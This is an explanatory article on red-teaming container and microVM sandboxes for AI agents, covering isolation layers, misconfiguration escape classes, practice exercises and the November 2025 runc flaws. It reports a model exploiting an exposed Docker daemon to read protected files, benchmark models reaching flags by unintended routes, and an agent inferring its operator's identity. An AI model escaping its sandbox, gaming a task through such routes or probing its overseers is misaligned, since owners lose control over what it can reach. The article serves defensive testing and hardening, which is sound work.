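# Red-team exercises against container and microVM boundaries for AI agent sandboxes

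## What separates an agent from the host, and what an exercise tests

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, and one of the most useful is a command line. An agent sandbox is the isolated environment where the agent's commands and code run, usually a container or a virtual machine. A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel, the core program that allocates memory, files and devices and controls what each process can access. The kernel isolates these processes from the rest of the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel. The host is the machine on which a container runs, and it can itself be virtual. A container escape means gaining access to host resources that the container should withhold. In a red-team exercise, people or models act as attackers and try to escape under safe conditions, so that the owner can repair the sandbox before an agent works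 in it.

### Why the attacker starts inside

Unlike an ordinary program, which runs instructions its developers wrote, an agent composes its commands as it runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explained in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that evaluators cannot easily predict which tools an agent will need, how well it will use them, or whether it will pursue goals nobody gave it. AISI's main concern there was accidental damage to infrastructure. Two other concerns go beyond accidents. Someone can plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, which is called indirect prompt injection, and a model can work around restrictions because they block its task.

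*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known early case of the latter from OpenAI's documentation of its o1 model. During a hacking evaluation, the model scanned the network and found that the evaluation host had a misconfigured control interface for Docker, the widely used container software. It used the interface to start containers and read protected files.

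In a conventional break-in, the first hard step is getting code to run on the target, and both attackers and defenders spend much of their effort on it. An agent skips this step because its owner has deliberately given it a shell. Marchand and colleagues therefore assume initial access and ask only whether the agent can leave the sandbox.

Whether the sandbox boundary holds is a separate question from whether the model behaves well. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, argues that a perfectly aligned model can still carry out a dangerous action if nothing around it limits what it can do, and that a hijacked model gains nothing if the execution layer refuses the action. The second claim is a little too strong, because a hijacked model can still misuse everything the sandbox permits, which for a coding agent may include the source code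 it is working on.

Less may happen inside the sandbox than its owner assumes. Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for testing models, runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. According to Inspect's *Sandboxing* documentation, custom tools run as part of the evaluation process, and only the work they explicitly pass to the sandbox runs in the container. The owner's first job is therefore to list which tools run where, because the container does not isolate tools that run outside it.

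### The layers of a Linux container

A container runtime, such as runc, sets up and starts containers, building each one from several separate kernel features. In an older white paper for the security firm NCC Group, Grattafiori sorted most of these features into those that segment (namespaces), those that limit (control groups) and those that restrict (reduced root powers, mandatory access control and user namespaces). System-call filtering also belongs in the last group.

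**Namespaces** determine what a process can see. Linux has eight kinds, covering mounted filesystems, process IDs, network interfaces, communication between processes, hostnames, user IDs, control groups and some clocks. A process with its own set of namespaces sees its own file tree and process list, and cannot address anything outside them. But a namespace only separates the resources it covers. The kernel log has no namespace (developers proposed one but never merged it), and all containers share the host's ordinary wall clock. Containers with separate network stacks can also still communicate, because by default Docker connects them through bridge interfaces, an arrangement it compares to physical machines plugged into one Ethernet switch.

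**Control groups** limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container can use, which keeps an agent's runaway loop from taking resources that other containers need. Docker states that they play no role in preventing one container from reaching another's data. An exercise that only looks for an escape does not test these limits, so the owner has to test them separately, for instance by using up memory on a spare host and checking whether the limit holds.

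Traditionally, a Unix process running as root bypassed every permission check. Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's rights into **capabilities**, which an administrator can switch on and off separately. Docker starts containers with only a short list of capabilities, so root in a default container cannot, for example, load a kernel module.

The units differ greatly in scope, though. According to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*, CAP_SYS_ADMIN is so broad that it "can plausibly be called 'the new root'". It covers mounting filesystems, creating most kinds of namespace, changing the device rules of control groups, and suspending the system-call filter of a process under trace, so it affects several of the other layers. An operator who adds it to get a build tool running grants much more privilege than the tool needs.

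**System-call filtering**, or seccomp, reduces the amount of kernel code an attacker can reach by limiting which system calls a program can make. Programs use system calls to request kernel operations such as opening a file or starting a process. There are hundreds of these calls, many of which a given program never uses. With seccomp, the kernel runs a small filter program at each call. The filter receives the call's number and raw arguments and returns an action: allow the call, log it, make it fail with an error, or kill the process.

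The filter cannot follow pointers, so it cannot check the file name an argument points to. This limit is deliberate, since otherwise a program could pass the check and then change the contents of memory before the kernel acted on them. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, states that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox", only a tool for people who build one. It suggests using the logging verdict to learn which calls an application needs. This works well for a web server, but a coding agent may need a compiler one day and a debugger the next, so its list is hard to fix in advance and probably ends up wider than the owner would like.

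**Mandatory access control** adds rules that the administrator writes and that processes cannot waive, even for files they own. Two common systems are AppArmor and SELinux. Kubernetes, the software that runs containers across many machines, defines AppArmor as restricting the access privileges of individual programs, and SELinux as assigning security labels to objects so that a policy can refer to them. Docker ships an AppArmor template, and Red Hat ships SELinux policies for Docker. Docker acknowledges that these overlap greatly with capabilities. Most of their value comes from that overlap, because if somebody grants one capability too many, the profile may still forbid what it would have allowed. This protection requires a host operating system that has the feature and has it switched on.

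**User namespaces**, one of the eight kinds above, map user IDs inside the container to different IDs on the host. Root in the container (user 0) can then be an unprivileged user outside, such as user 100000, so a process that escapes has almost no rights on the host. Docker has supported this since version 1.10 but leaves it off by default, so in a default installation root in the container is the host's root user, restricted only by the other layers.

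All six layers depend on the kernel that the container shares with the host. A configuration error in one layer leaves the others in place, but the layers are much less independent against a flaw in the kernel itself. O'Reilly's *Docker security* says such a flaw could let a process in a container break out and take over the system. Seccomp can help beforehand by making the faulty code unreachable, but an attacker who gains control of the kernel also controls the code that enforces namespaces, capabilities and user mappings.

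Unlike a container, a virtual machine has its own kernel, and a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates it from the host. A kernel flaw that would let an attacker escape a container gives them control of only the virtual machine. To reach the host, they also need a flaw in the hypervisor or the devices it emulates. Microsoft advises customers who run workloads from mutually hostile parties to "only trust a hypervisor". Virtual machines add more overhead than containers, which microVMs, minimal virtual machines built to start fast, are designed to reduce. According to Marchand and colleagues, large inference providers typically use microVMs or comparable designs, while much of the open-source agent software and local developer tooling relies on standard Docker containers. A virtual machine does not protect against careless configuration. Docker points out that nothing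 prevents an owner from sharing the host's root filesystem with one.

### Escalation and escape

Privilege escalation means gaining more rights than the owner gave, either inside the sandbox or on the host. It differs from an escape, although incident reports often conflate the two.

An agent might run as an ordinary user in a container, with write access to a host directory that its owner has shared for convenience. The directory contains a settings file that determines what rights the next container gets. The host's root user owns the file, so the agent can read it but not change it. If a faulty helper program in the container lets the agent become root there, this is only escalation, because nothing on the host has changed. But without user namespaces, root in the container has the same user ID as root on the host, and the kernel checks permissions by that ID, so the agent can now write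 to the file. If the agent changes the file, this is an escape, because it has altered a host resource that it had no right to alter.

AISI warns in its Inspect documentation that a malicious agent with write access to a single host directory could rewrite the file that configures later runs. Inspect therefore blocks writable host directories unless the user overrides the block. The owner of another system can test for the problem harmlessly by putting a root-owned marker file in each shared directory and trying to change its text as root in the container. Sharing the directory read-only or copying the data into the container fixes the problem, and user namespaces limit the damage if someone leaves the directory writable.

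Becoming root in a container and escaping to the host can each happen without the other. An agent that becomes root in a well-configured container may gain little. An agent that can give orders to the Docker daemon, the background service that creates containers and normally runs as root, may not need to escalate inside its container, because the daemon can create another with the whole host filesystem attached. AISI advises against relying on a non-root user to contain an adversarial model, since a capable one may get root in its container. It therefore seems sensible to run an exercise twice, once from an ordinary account and once from root. If only the second run ends in an escape, the sandbox depends on the container image having no escalation flaws, which is hard to ensure when the image is full of developer tools.

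### Where the boundary fails

Boundaries fail in three places: the configuration, the runtime and the kernel. The network is a separate way out. The table outlines each of these. A flag, in the first row, is a secret string kept beyond the boundary, so retrieving it proves that someone crossed.

| Place | Root cause | Precondition | Harmless test | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A setting gives the container more than its work needs | The setting is active in the deployed sandbox, not just in a template | Compare the running container with a written list of permitted settings; put a flag on the host | Remove the setting |
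| Runtime | A bug in the software that sets up or manages containers | A vulnerable version, often with some attacker influence over the image or start-up | Compare the installed version with the fixed version in the advisory | Update the runtime |
| Kernel | A bug in kernel code that the container shares | A vulnerable kernel, and a permitted system call that reaches the bug | Compare the kernel version with the advisory; list the calls that the filter permits | Update the kernel, narrow the filter, or give the sandbox its own kernel |
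| Network | The sandbox can reach a service that it should not | An open route, sometimes with a usable credential | Try to connect to a listener that the tester owns | Cut the network, or permit named destinations only |

A misconfiguration weakens isolation even when the software has no flaw, so a vendor patch won't fix it. Examples are privileged mode, which turns off most of the layers described above, and a Docker control socket that the container can reach. Much agent development involves developer tooling, improvised test harnesses and fast-moving prototypes, and AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that such misconfigurations easily arise in all three.

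A runtime flaw can let an agent escape even when the owner has configured every setting correctly. Rashidi's example is "Leaky Vessels", publicly catalogued as CVE-2024-21626. In the affected versions, runc leaked an open reference to a host directory, and a crafted container could use it to reach the host's filesystem. The fix is an update, which the operator must install. AISI cautions that Inspect's start-up checks confirm only that Docker has the necessary features, and do not look for missing security updates in Docker, runc or the host's operating system.

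Marchand and colleagues sort escapes slightly differently, by component: orchestration (the software that manages containers across machines), engine and runtime, and kernel. They include bad settings under the component that has them. This works well for a catalogue of attacks, but separating settings from bugs is more useful to an owner who wants to know what to repair.

The network needs its own row because an agent can do harm through it without escaping the container. AISI's guidance rates isolation on three axes, tooling, host and network, and a sandbox can be strong on one and weak on another. Egress, the traffic that leaves the sandbox, is also easy to allow by accident. Inspect generates a Docker configuration with networking off, but a user who supplies a custom configuration, even just to change a memory limit, replaces the generated one entirely, including the line that disables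 networking. Docker's default then applies, which allows outbound internet access.

The network can also give an agent a path to the host. Docker warns that if its control interface is exposed over the network, containers may be able to reach it even when a firewall blocks other machines.

An agent can learn about its operator even when its network access is tightly restricted. AISI put an agent named OpenClaw in a sandbox whose only initial outbound access was through internal proxies to language-model services, and asked it to learn what it could about its environment. The agent identified the institute by name, partly from domain names in certificates and network settings. It also inferred its operator's full name, described part of the cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of research activity. A test that only checks whether the agent retrieved a flag from the host would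 not have counted any of this as a failure.

### Threat models, and two ways to read a result

Whether the OpenClaw result counts as a failure depends on the threat model, which defines who the attacker is, what they start with, what counts as success, and what is out of scope. Without a threat model, it is also unclear what "the sandbox held" means.

In Marchand and colleagues' exercise, the attacker is a model with a shell in a Linux container, usually as root, with network access to the host and the internet. It is told to escape but not which weakness is present. It succeeds if it reads a file on the host outside all of the container's namespaces. Nobody monitors the attacker, stealth does not matter, and the only time pressure is a limit on how much text the model may process. The exercise excludes attacks on the hypervisor, leaks through hardware behaviour and persuasion of human operators.

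The hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 used a very different threat model for its new coding-agent category. As Rashidi reports, contestants controlled something the agent would read, such as a web page or a repository, and had to exploit a flaw in the agent software through a common use of that software. Jailbreaks that crossed no security boundary did not count, nor did exploits that needed the agent to run in an unsafe or permission-less mode. The contest's attacker is an outsider who works through the agent, whereas in the benchmark the agent itself is the attacker, so a product could do well under one model and badly under the other.

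The second thing to settle in advance is whether the exercise measures the attacker or tests the configuration. Marchand and colleagues' SandboxEscapeBench measures the attacker. Its designers plant a known weakness and confirm with a reference solution that it is exploitable, so the only unknown is whether the model can find and use it. Success or failure is therefore evidence about the model, given its budget and tools. A success is evidence about a different sandbox only if that sandbox has the same weakness.

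An owner tests a configuration to find out whether the sandbox has a hole. AISI's engineering team ran this kind of exercise on its own research platform, using frontier models to look for misconfigurations, and described it in July 2026. A verified escape proves that a hole exists, but a run without an escape may mean either that there is no hole or that this attacker missed it.

How reassuring a clean result is therefore depends on the attacker's strength. If an attacker finds a certain kind of hole with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, it misses the hole in all of *n* runs with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For five runs, that is about 8% if *p* = 0.4 but about 77% if *p* = 0.05, in which case five clean runs provide almost no evidence that the hole is absent. Runs of the same model are not independent, because a model tends to miss the same things each time, so the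 true chance of missing the hole in every run is likely higher. The natural way to estimate *p* is an exercise of the first kind, on planted holes that resemble the ones the owner fears.

A single run can also do both jobs, sometimes without anyone planning it. While Marchand and colleagues were developing their benchmark, models reached the flag by four unintended routes, two of which used default login credentials in the virtual machine around the container. These runs did not measure the intended skill, because the models had bypassed the planted weakness. They were still successful tests of the configuration, and the designers used them to harden the set-up.

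## Practice clusters with deliberate misconfigurations

Teams can use planted weaknesses to train people as well as to measure models, and they can get them ready-made. Madhu Akula built Kubernetes Goat, a free, open-source Kubernetes cluster that is insecure on purpose, so that others could practise attacking and repairing it. A cluster is a set of machines, called nodes, that Kubernetes manages together. Each node runs containers in pods, which are small groups of containers that share a network address. If a company gives each coding agent a pod, the node is the host that the agents must not reach.

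In the conference talk *Practical Kubernetes Security Learning using Kubernetes Goat*, Akula (2021) matched the scenarios to real vulnerabilities and explained how defenders could learn from them. The project's README, as reproduced in the Ecosyste.ms index of open-source software, lists 22 scenarios. The most relevant to an agent sandbox are an escape from a container to the host, the misuse of Docker from inside a container, and an account with more rights in the cluster than it needs. Another, in which a container uses up memory and processor time, tests control groups rather than the boundary. Eight scenarios are about defence. Two of these compare a configuration with published benchmarks, and the other six introduce tools that audit a cluster, enforce policies or watch running containers.

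The project is still active, though parts of it are dated. The README marks a scenario about an old version of the package manager Helm as deprecated. The copy at Ecosyste.ms lists the last change as February 2025, while *kubernetes-goat*, an entry in a software directory, lists the latest update as April 2026. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / madhuakula/kubernetes-goat issues and pull requests*, an undated listing, shows several automated proposals to update web components in one of the practice applications still open after a month or two. This isn't a serious problem on a range that is meant to be vulnerable, but old components may have flaws that nobody planted, so an attacker may get in by a route that isn't in the guide.

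Kubernetes Goat's maintainers ask users in the README not to run it alongside production systems, and recommend an isolated environment. Isolation matters because the installer needs administrator access to a cluster and adds its weaknesses to whichever cluster it runs against. The safest arrangement is probably a disposable virtual machine with its own cluster and no route to the company network, so that the boundary under test sits inside a second, stronger one.

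The choice of cluster also affects what an escape can reach. Kubernetes Goat runs on the managed services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and on small local distributions such as kind. Because kind runs each node as a privileged Docker container, escaping a pod leads to a container that shares the laptop's kernel and has few restrictions. On a cloud service, the node may hold credentials for the cloud account. Teams should therefore run kind inside a virtual machine and create cloud clusters in a separate, empty account.

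### The running order of an exercise

A person can work through Kubernetes Goat alone with the guide, but a team testing whether it would notice and fix a bad setting in its own agent platform needs a more structured exercise.

An exercise starts with a written scope, signed by the owner of the machines. The document lists the machines and accounts the attackers may touch, the hours, the forbidden techniques, and what to do if they find a real password. Any target not listed is out of bounds, including the virtual machine around the cluster and the people who run the exercise. The document also defines success, for example as reading a flag on the node's filesystem. If the attacker is an AI model, its instructions include these rules, but the team should not rely on the model to follow them and must use a firewall to block whatever is out of scope.

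Attackers start with a shell in one container, with the same user account, tools and network access as a real agent. If the container on the range is more permissive than the one in production, an escape from it is weak evidence that production is vulnerable. The attackers should know about as much as the threat model assumes. Human attackers can work without knowing which weakness is present, as the model does in Marchand and colleagues' benchmark, if the referee picks the scenario and the attackers don't read the guide.

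The team then divides into attackers, defenders and a neutral referee. The defenders get only the logs and alerts they would normally have. It is reasonable to tell them the week of the exercise but not the hour, since knowing the hour would make them watch the screen more closely than usual. The referee knows the planted weakness, follows both sides, and decides whether disputed actions were within the rules. In a small team, people can swap sides between runs, but the referee needs to stay out of both, because someone who has just defended the cluster has an interest in how the attack is scored.

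Before each run, the referee checks that the flag is in place, the target services are up, outside traffic is blocked, and a prepared solution can reach the flag through the planted weakness. Without this check, a failed attack could mean either that the attackers missed the weakness or that the weakness wasn't working.

Stop conditions belong in the written rules too, because people argue about them once a run is going well. The referee should halt the run if:

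- traffic from the range reaches an address outside it;
- anyone finds a real credential or personal data;
- an attacker gets access to the outer virtual machine;
- the logs stop arriving;
- a target fails to start or crashes.

The referee also needs a quick way to halt everything. Pausing the outer virtual machine is better than deleting it, since a paused machine keeps its memory and disk for the investigation.

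During the run, the team records every command with its time, the pod's exact configuration, requests to the cluster's control interface, network connections and alerts. The team should send these records to a machine outside the cluster immediately, because an attacker who controls the node can alter any log stored there. A new flag for each run prevents an old copy from counting as a success. The team also records when the attackers got the flag, when the first alert fired, and when a defender acted on it. If an alert fires at 10:09, the attackers read the flag at 10:14 and nobody opens the alert until 10:40, detection worked but the response came too late, so the team may need a better on-call arrangement more than a better alert.

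In the debrief, preferably held on the day of the exercise, both sides go through a shared timeline. They identify the setting that let the attackers out and how it got there. Often somebody needed it for a tool or copied it from a template that other pods use. If it came from a template, fixing one pod leaves the others exposed, so the team should change the template and add a rule that rejects the setting. Each fix gets a named owner and a due date.

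After the repair, the team repeats the test from the same starting position with a fresh flag. If the attack fails, the team should check why. It is good evidence if the new rule blocked the attack, but a timeout may only mean that something on the range has broken. The team also has to run the agent's normal work, because if the agent can't compile anything, someone will soon exempt its sandbox from the rule. A failed repeat is much stronger evidence than a failed open-ended search, since the referee knows that the route worked before the repair and works through it deliberately. The result covers only that route, but the team can easily check whether the rule applies more widely by planting the same weakness in another pod or another part of the cluster.

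### Configuration escape classes

The weaknesses in such an exercise come from a fairly short list. MITRE's *TID-207*, an entry on container escape in a public catalogue of threats, groups excessive permissions and misconfigurations with exploitable system calls and management functions, and notes that a single one can be enough for an escape. It therefore makes sense to plant one weakness at a time, because if there are two, the escape may still work after one is fixed.

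Two public documents contain most of the fixes. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* define three policies. Privileged restricts nothing and is for trusted infrastructure. Baseline blocks known ways to escalate privileges while still letting ordinary applications run. Restricted adds current hardening practice to Baseline, which makes it less compatible with some applications. The CIS benchmarks, from the Center for Internet Security, are numbered checklists for auditing a whole installation. Section 5.1 of the Kubernetes benchmark covers accounts and access rights, and section 5.2 covers pods.

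A reviewer can find most of these weaknesses by reading the pod's manifest, the text file that describes the pod to Kubernetes. The names in the table are fields in that file, except in rows that mention the node or a role.

| Class | Why it defeats isolation | What a reviewer looks for | Setting that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | The container gets every capability and the host's devices, and most other restrictions fall away | `privileged: true` on any container in the pod | `privileged: false` (Baseline; CIS 5.2.2) |
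| Exposed Docker control socket | Anyone who can give the Docker daemon orders can have it create a container with any rights | A `hostPath` volume that contains the Docker socket; on the node, a daemon that accepts network connections | No `hostPath` volumes (Baseline); on the node, a daemon that listens only locally or demands client certificates |
| Writable host mount | The container can change files that programs on the host later read or run | A `hostPath` volume, above all one without `readOnly: true` | No `hostPath` volumes (Baseline); temporary or managed storage instead |
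| Excess capabilities | Each one returns part of root's power, and a broad one such as CAP_SYS_ADMIN weakens several layers | Any name under `capabilities.add` | Only names on the Baseline list; under Restricted, drop all and add back at most `NET_BIND_SERVICE` |
| Shared process namespace | The container sees the host's processes, and with enough rights can read their data or interfere with them | `hostPID: true` | `hostPID: false`, or no such line (Baseline; CIS 5.2.3) |
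| Over-broad service account | The agent can ask the cluster for things that its container withholds, such as secrets or a new pod with weaker settings | The pod's `serviceAccountName`, then every role that the account holds | `automountServiceAccountToken: false` if the agent needs no access; otherwise a role with only the rights it needs (CIS 5.1) |

**Privileged mode** has legitimate uses, such as managing a node's network. According to Tenable's *5.2.2 Minimize the admission of privileged containers*, a container in this mode "can do almost everything that the host can do". CIS therefore advises putting the few pods that need it under a separate policy that only certain accounts can use. The usual reason to consider it for a coding agent is that the agent has to build container images, and making the pod privileged is the simplest way to run Docker inside it. If the agent submits its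 source code to a separate build service instead, its pod doesn't need to be privileged.

The **Docker control socket** is the file through which local programs send orders to the Docker daemon. Some owners mistakenly rely on mounting it read-only, which stops the container from replacing or deleting the socket file but not from sending requests through it. The standards have no separate rule for the socket because their ban on host paths covers it. Other container runtimes also have control sockets, so a reviewer who searches manifests only for "docker" will miss some.

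Baseline forbids every **host mount**, even read-only ones, which can still expose passwords and keys. Restricted limits pods to eight kinds of volume, but one of them, the persistent volume claim, leaves a gap. The claim refers to storage defined elsewhere in the cluster, and that definition can point to a directory on a node. The pod's manifest shows only the claim. Mirantis' *5. Kubernetes policies*, a vendor's list of the CIS controls, includes a recommendation to limit who can create persistent volumes, and this gap is one reason for it.

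Baseline lets a manifest add any of 13 **capabilities**, including those for changing a file's owner and ending other users' processes, but not CAP_SYS_ADMIN. It restricts only additions, so a container keeps whatever capabilities its runtime grants by default. Restricted requires a manifest to drop all capabilities and lets it add back only the one for listening on low-numbered network ports, which few coding agents need.

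The **shared process namespace** can cause a false alarm because its field, `shareProcessNamespace`, has a name similar to `hostPID`. Setting `hostPID` removes the separation between the container's processes and the node's, while `shareProcessNamespace` only lets containers in the same pod see each other's processes. That may be unwise if one of them holds a secret that the agent should not have, but it doesn't expose the host.

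**Service accounts** differ from the other five weaknesses because the container itself may be configured correctly. A service account is the identity a pod uses when it talks to the cluster's control interface, and by default Kubernetes places a credential for it inside the pod, where an agent with a shell can read it. If the account can create pods, the agent can request one with any of those five weaknesses, and only a policy that rejects such pods would prevent it. If the account can also change that policy's settings, the agent can remove that protection too. The CIS list from Mirantis covers an account's rights, which the Pod Security Standards don't, and also recommends restricting who can create service account tokens. A reviewer should be suspicious of any role with a wildcard, because the wildcard also covers resources added to the cluster later.

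### Making the fixes stick

A correct manifest protects one pod until somebody edits it. Kubernetes enforces a standard by checking each pod at admission, when it accepts or rejects the request to create the pod. An administrator chooses the policy by labeling a Kubernetes namespace, a named division of the cluster unrelated to Linux namespaces. The CIS benchmark, in Aqua Security's *5.2 Pod Security Standards*, calls for such a control in every namespace with user workloads. The benchmark marks its checks for this control as manual, so a person has to decide whether the cluster complies.

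The label has several modes, and it is easy to choose one that blocks nothing. Trend Micro's guidance for Amazon's managed Kubernetes service includes one example that enforces Restricted in a single namespace and another that applies Baseline to all namespaces in a mode that only warns. In that mode, Kubernetes displays a message and creates the pod anyway. Warnings are useful for finding out what a stricter policy would break, but they don't protect against an agent that creates its own pods, because no person may ever see the message.

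Admission also doesn't affect pods that are already running. If an administrator tightens the label, an existing privileged pod keeps running with all its rights until someone replaces it. In the repeat test, the team should therefore confirm that the attackers start in a pod created after the repair.

A manifest can be insecure because of a setting it omits. The Baseline policy forbids a pod from explicitly turning off system-call filtering but accepts a manifest that doesn't mention it. Kubernetes then applies no filter unless the administrator has set a default on the node. The Restricted policy requires the manifest to name a filter. Reviewers also need to check more than the main container, because a pod can have init containers, which run before it, and ephemeral containers, which someone attaches later for debugging. An agent needs only one non-compliant container to exploit, and Kubernetes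 rejects the whole pod if it finds one of any kind.

Restricted gets in the way of some ordinary development work in a pod that runs an agent's code. It requires a non-root user and blocks the usual ways of becoming root, so the agent cannot install system packages while it works. If the agent's tasks are predictable, the owner can put the tools into the image beforehand. If they aren't, the owner can enforce Baseline and switch on user namespaces, so that root in the container is an unprivileged user on the node. This option is easier to recommend now that user namespaces are generally available, as of Kubernetes 1.36 in April 2026 (Last Week in Cloud Native, *Week 18*, 2026).

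### The Docker interface on OpenAI's test host

In the best-known case, from 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o1, called o1-preview, read protected files through an accidentally misconfigured Docker interface. OpenAI had not yet applied its safety measures to the model. A forum comment, *Surprising misuse and alignment relevant excerpts*, reproduces OpenAI's account. The model's task was to exploit a flaw in software on another container, but a bug in the test infrastructure had kept that container from starting. When the model couldn't connect, it suspected a fault in the network's naming service and scanned the network. It didn't find its target, but it discovered that the Docker daemon on the evaluation host accepted its connections.

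OpenAI noted that its infrastructure did not rely on Docker to separate containers from the host, which was itself a virtual machine. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a model could have broken out of a boundary OpenAI trusted. It is better evidence of how such accidents happen. The model had a goal, the intended route was broken, and a misconfiguration left another one open. A referee who had checked that the target was running would have cancelled the attempt before it began.

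The fault was in the host's settings, which left the daemon reachable over the network, so a review of the container's own configuration would have found nothing wrong. An owner can test for this harmlessly by trying to open a connection to the daemon's port from inside the sandbox, then closing it without sending a request. If the connection opens, the owner should stop the daemon from listening on the network. A firewall rule between the sandbox and the host is a sensible addition, in case somebody switches the listener back on.

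OpenAI classed the behaviour as reward hacking, which means getting the score by a route the designers did not intend. In its December 2024 system card for the finished o1, OpenAI wrote that its cybersecurity tests had not shown the reward hacking it saw with o1-preview. The model may have improved, but that is a poor reason to leave the interface open, since the next model may behave differently. Test environments have continued to have such faults. OpenAI reported that in 2026 a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator gave models internet access they had been told they did not have.

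### What planted weaknesses can teach

A practice cluster is best at teaching people to recognize misconfigurations. Someone who has escaped from a pod to its node through a single line in a manifest will probably notice that line in a colleague's pull request. This skill also transfers most directly to production, because the fields have the same names there. Learning these misconfigurations is worth the effort, since Marchand and colleagues found that large models reliably escape through the most common classes.

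Repair is harder to learn from a guided range, because the guide ends when the learner finds the vulnerability. The *OWASP K8s Vulnerable Cluster Playground* partly fixes this. In it, iximiuz Labs gives the user a small cluster with a random weakness from a 2025 list of the ten main Kubernetes risks. After the user scans and repairs the cluster, the software plants another weakness. This is closer to real work because the user doesn't know which weakness to expect. However, the exercise depends on a scanner that already detects these faults, so a user could get good at following its output without learning to read a configuration. A team can correct for this by having people review the manifests before they run the scanner.

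The main reason to take the trouble of running a full exercise is that incident response improves only when defenders take part. The benchmark by Marchand and colleagues deliberately excludes them. On a practice cluster, a team can find out whether its alerts reach anyone and whether that person knows how to isolate a node without destroying the evidence.

Practice on these clusters can create false confidence for two reasons. First, participants know that there is a weakness, so they keep looking until they find it, whereas in an ordinary review most manifests are fine and attention drifts. Some runs should therefore have no planted weakness, and the referee should count false alarms as well as misses. Second, the answers are public. Akula published Kubernetes Goat in 2020 with a step-by-step guide, and a language model may well have been trained on it. A model that solves these scenarios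 may be recalling the guide. A security product may similarly be tuned to the scenarios its vendor uses to demonstrate it, and the Kubernetes Goat website encourages such demonstrations. Marchand and colleagues keep a private set of tasks in addition to their public one. A team testing a model or a product should likewise change the scenarios or write its own.

Exercises with planted weaknesses can only cover flaws that someone already knows about. A cluster without any of the six misconfigurations may still run a container runtime with an undisclosed bug, as every runc user did before the disclosures of November 2025. Good settings help somewhat against such bugs. The Kubernetes tutorial on the standards describes Restricted as hardening against both known and unknown privilege escalations, which is plausible, since a process with fewer rights and fewer system calls can reach less of the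 faulty code. But an exercise with planted weaknesses does not measure how much protection this adds.

A team can still practise responding to an escape through an unknown flaw. The referee gives the attackers a root shell on a node in the practice cluster, as if they had already escaped. The defenders then have to notice the intrusion, work out which other pods and credentials are at risk, and isolate the node.

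## The runc vulnerabilities of November 2025

In November 2025, the maintainers of runc disclosed three flaws that could let a container take over its host even without any of the misconfigurations described above. Docker, Podman and Kubernetes use runc by default to create containers. Other programs decide what to run and download the image, then call runc to build the container. *New Vulnerabilities in runC Allow Container Escape* (Oleyarsh, 2025) lists what runc sets up before the container's own process starts: namespaces, control groups, the filesystem and mounts, which make a file or directory appear at a chosen place in the file tree.

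Much of this work requires root privileges on the host, so runc normally runs as root. While a container starts, and before all of its restrictions are in place, runc also handles files from the container's image, which an attacker may have written. If runc makes a mistake at this stage, the container may run without one of those restrictions until it stops, and a reviewer who reads the manifest won't notice.

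CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, warns that an attacker who escapes a container could reach the node's kubelet, the program that manages its pods. The attacker could then control every other pod on the node, including any that run other agents.

### Three flaws with one root cause

*runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025), the maintainers' advisory, covers the three flaws together because they are closely related. In each case, runc looked up a path inside the container and acted on whatever it found there. The container's contents could redirect that path, for instance through a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), so that a step meant to protect the host acted on the wrong file.

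The dangerous targets are in /proc, a directory through which the kernel reports on processes and accepts changes to its settings. Some of these settings apply to the whole machine, and a container that can change them may be able to crash the host or make the kernel run a program outside the container with full root privileges. Runtimes therefore hide the files that control these settings or make them read-only.

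CVE-2025-31133 is a flaw in how runc hides sensitive files from a container. Runc covers each file by mounting the container's null device, /dev/null, over it, but it didn't check that this was still the null device. If it was instead a link to a file in /proc, runc made that file writable from the container. While the maintainers were preparing a fix, Li Fubang found a milder variant. If the null device was missing, runc ignored the error and left the sensitive file uncovered.

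CVE-2025-52565 results from the same mistake in another step. Runc gives the container a console by mounting a terminal file at a fixed path, but it didn't check that the file was really a terminal.

CVE-2025-52881 let an attacker redirect runc's writes to /proc. To apply an AppArmor profile or SELinux label, runc writes the label to a file there. An attacker could redirect this write to a file where it had no effect, so the container started without its profile or label. Worse, the attacker could redirect it to a file that controls a host-wide setting, which runc then changed with root privileges.

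Runc's maintainers had fixed a simpler version of this third flaw in 2019. According to OSV's advisory *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025), that fix only made runc check that it was writing to a real /proc file, not that the file was the right one. The maintainers knew about the gap and had discussed it at conferences, but two researchers independently reported the flaw before a more thorough fix was ready.

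It is safer to open a file once without following links, check that it is the expected one, and keep using the open file instead of looking up its name again. Polatel (2025) explained in *Re*, a reply to the advisory, that the runtime syd-oci already did this with the null device and exited if the check failed. Several patches that OSV lists move runc towards the same method.

The fixed versions are runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. The maintainers no longer support versions 1.1 and earlier and did not patch them. There are more than 20 patches, and some help with several flaws, so Sarai recommends applying them all.

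### Who can supply the mount settings

All three attacks require a container that starts with custom mount settings. An attacker can supply these through an untrusted image or a Dockerfile (the text file of instructions for building an image). The maintainers confirmed that an ordinary Docker build is enough to exploit the third flaw.

An agent meets this precondition if it can build images or request new containers with its own settings, but not if it only has a shell in a running container whose image and mounts someone else chose. It can also meet the precondition without bad intent, by cloning a repository and building its Dockerfile. A separate build service moves this risk to the build machine, which should therefore be disposable and hold no credentials for anything else.

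CNCF considers the risk much lower for organizations that run only hardened, controlled images and check their deployments automatically. This is reasonable for a company that deploys its own web service, but a coding agent may write a new Dockerfile every hour in its normal work, and nobody vets the file before the build starts.

Sarai scored each flaw 7.3 out of 10 under runc's own threat model, but cautioned that the scores would likely be much higher for a networked system such as Docker or Kubernetes. There was no known exploitation when Velasco wrote about the disclosure in *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access*.

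### Which defence helps against which flaw

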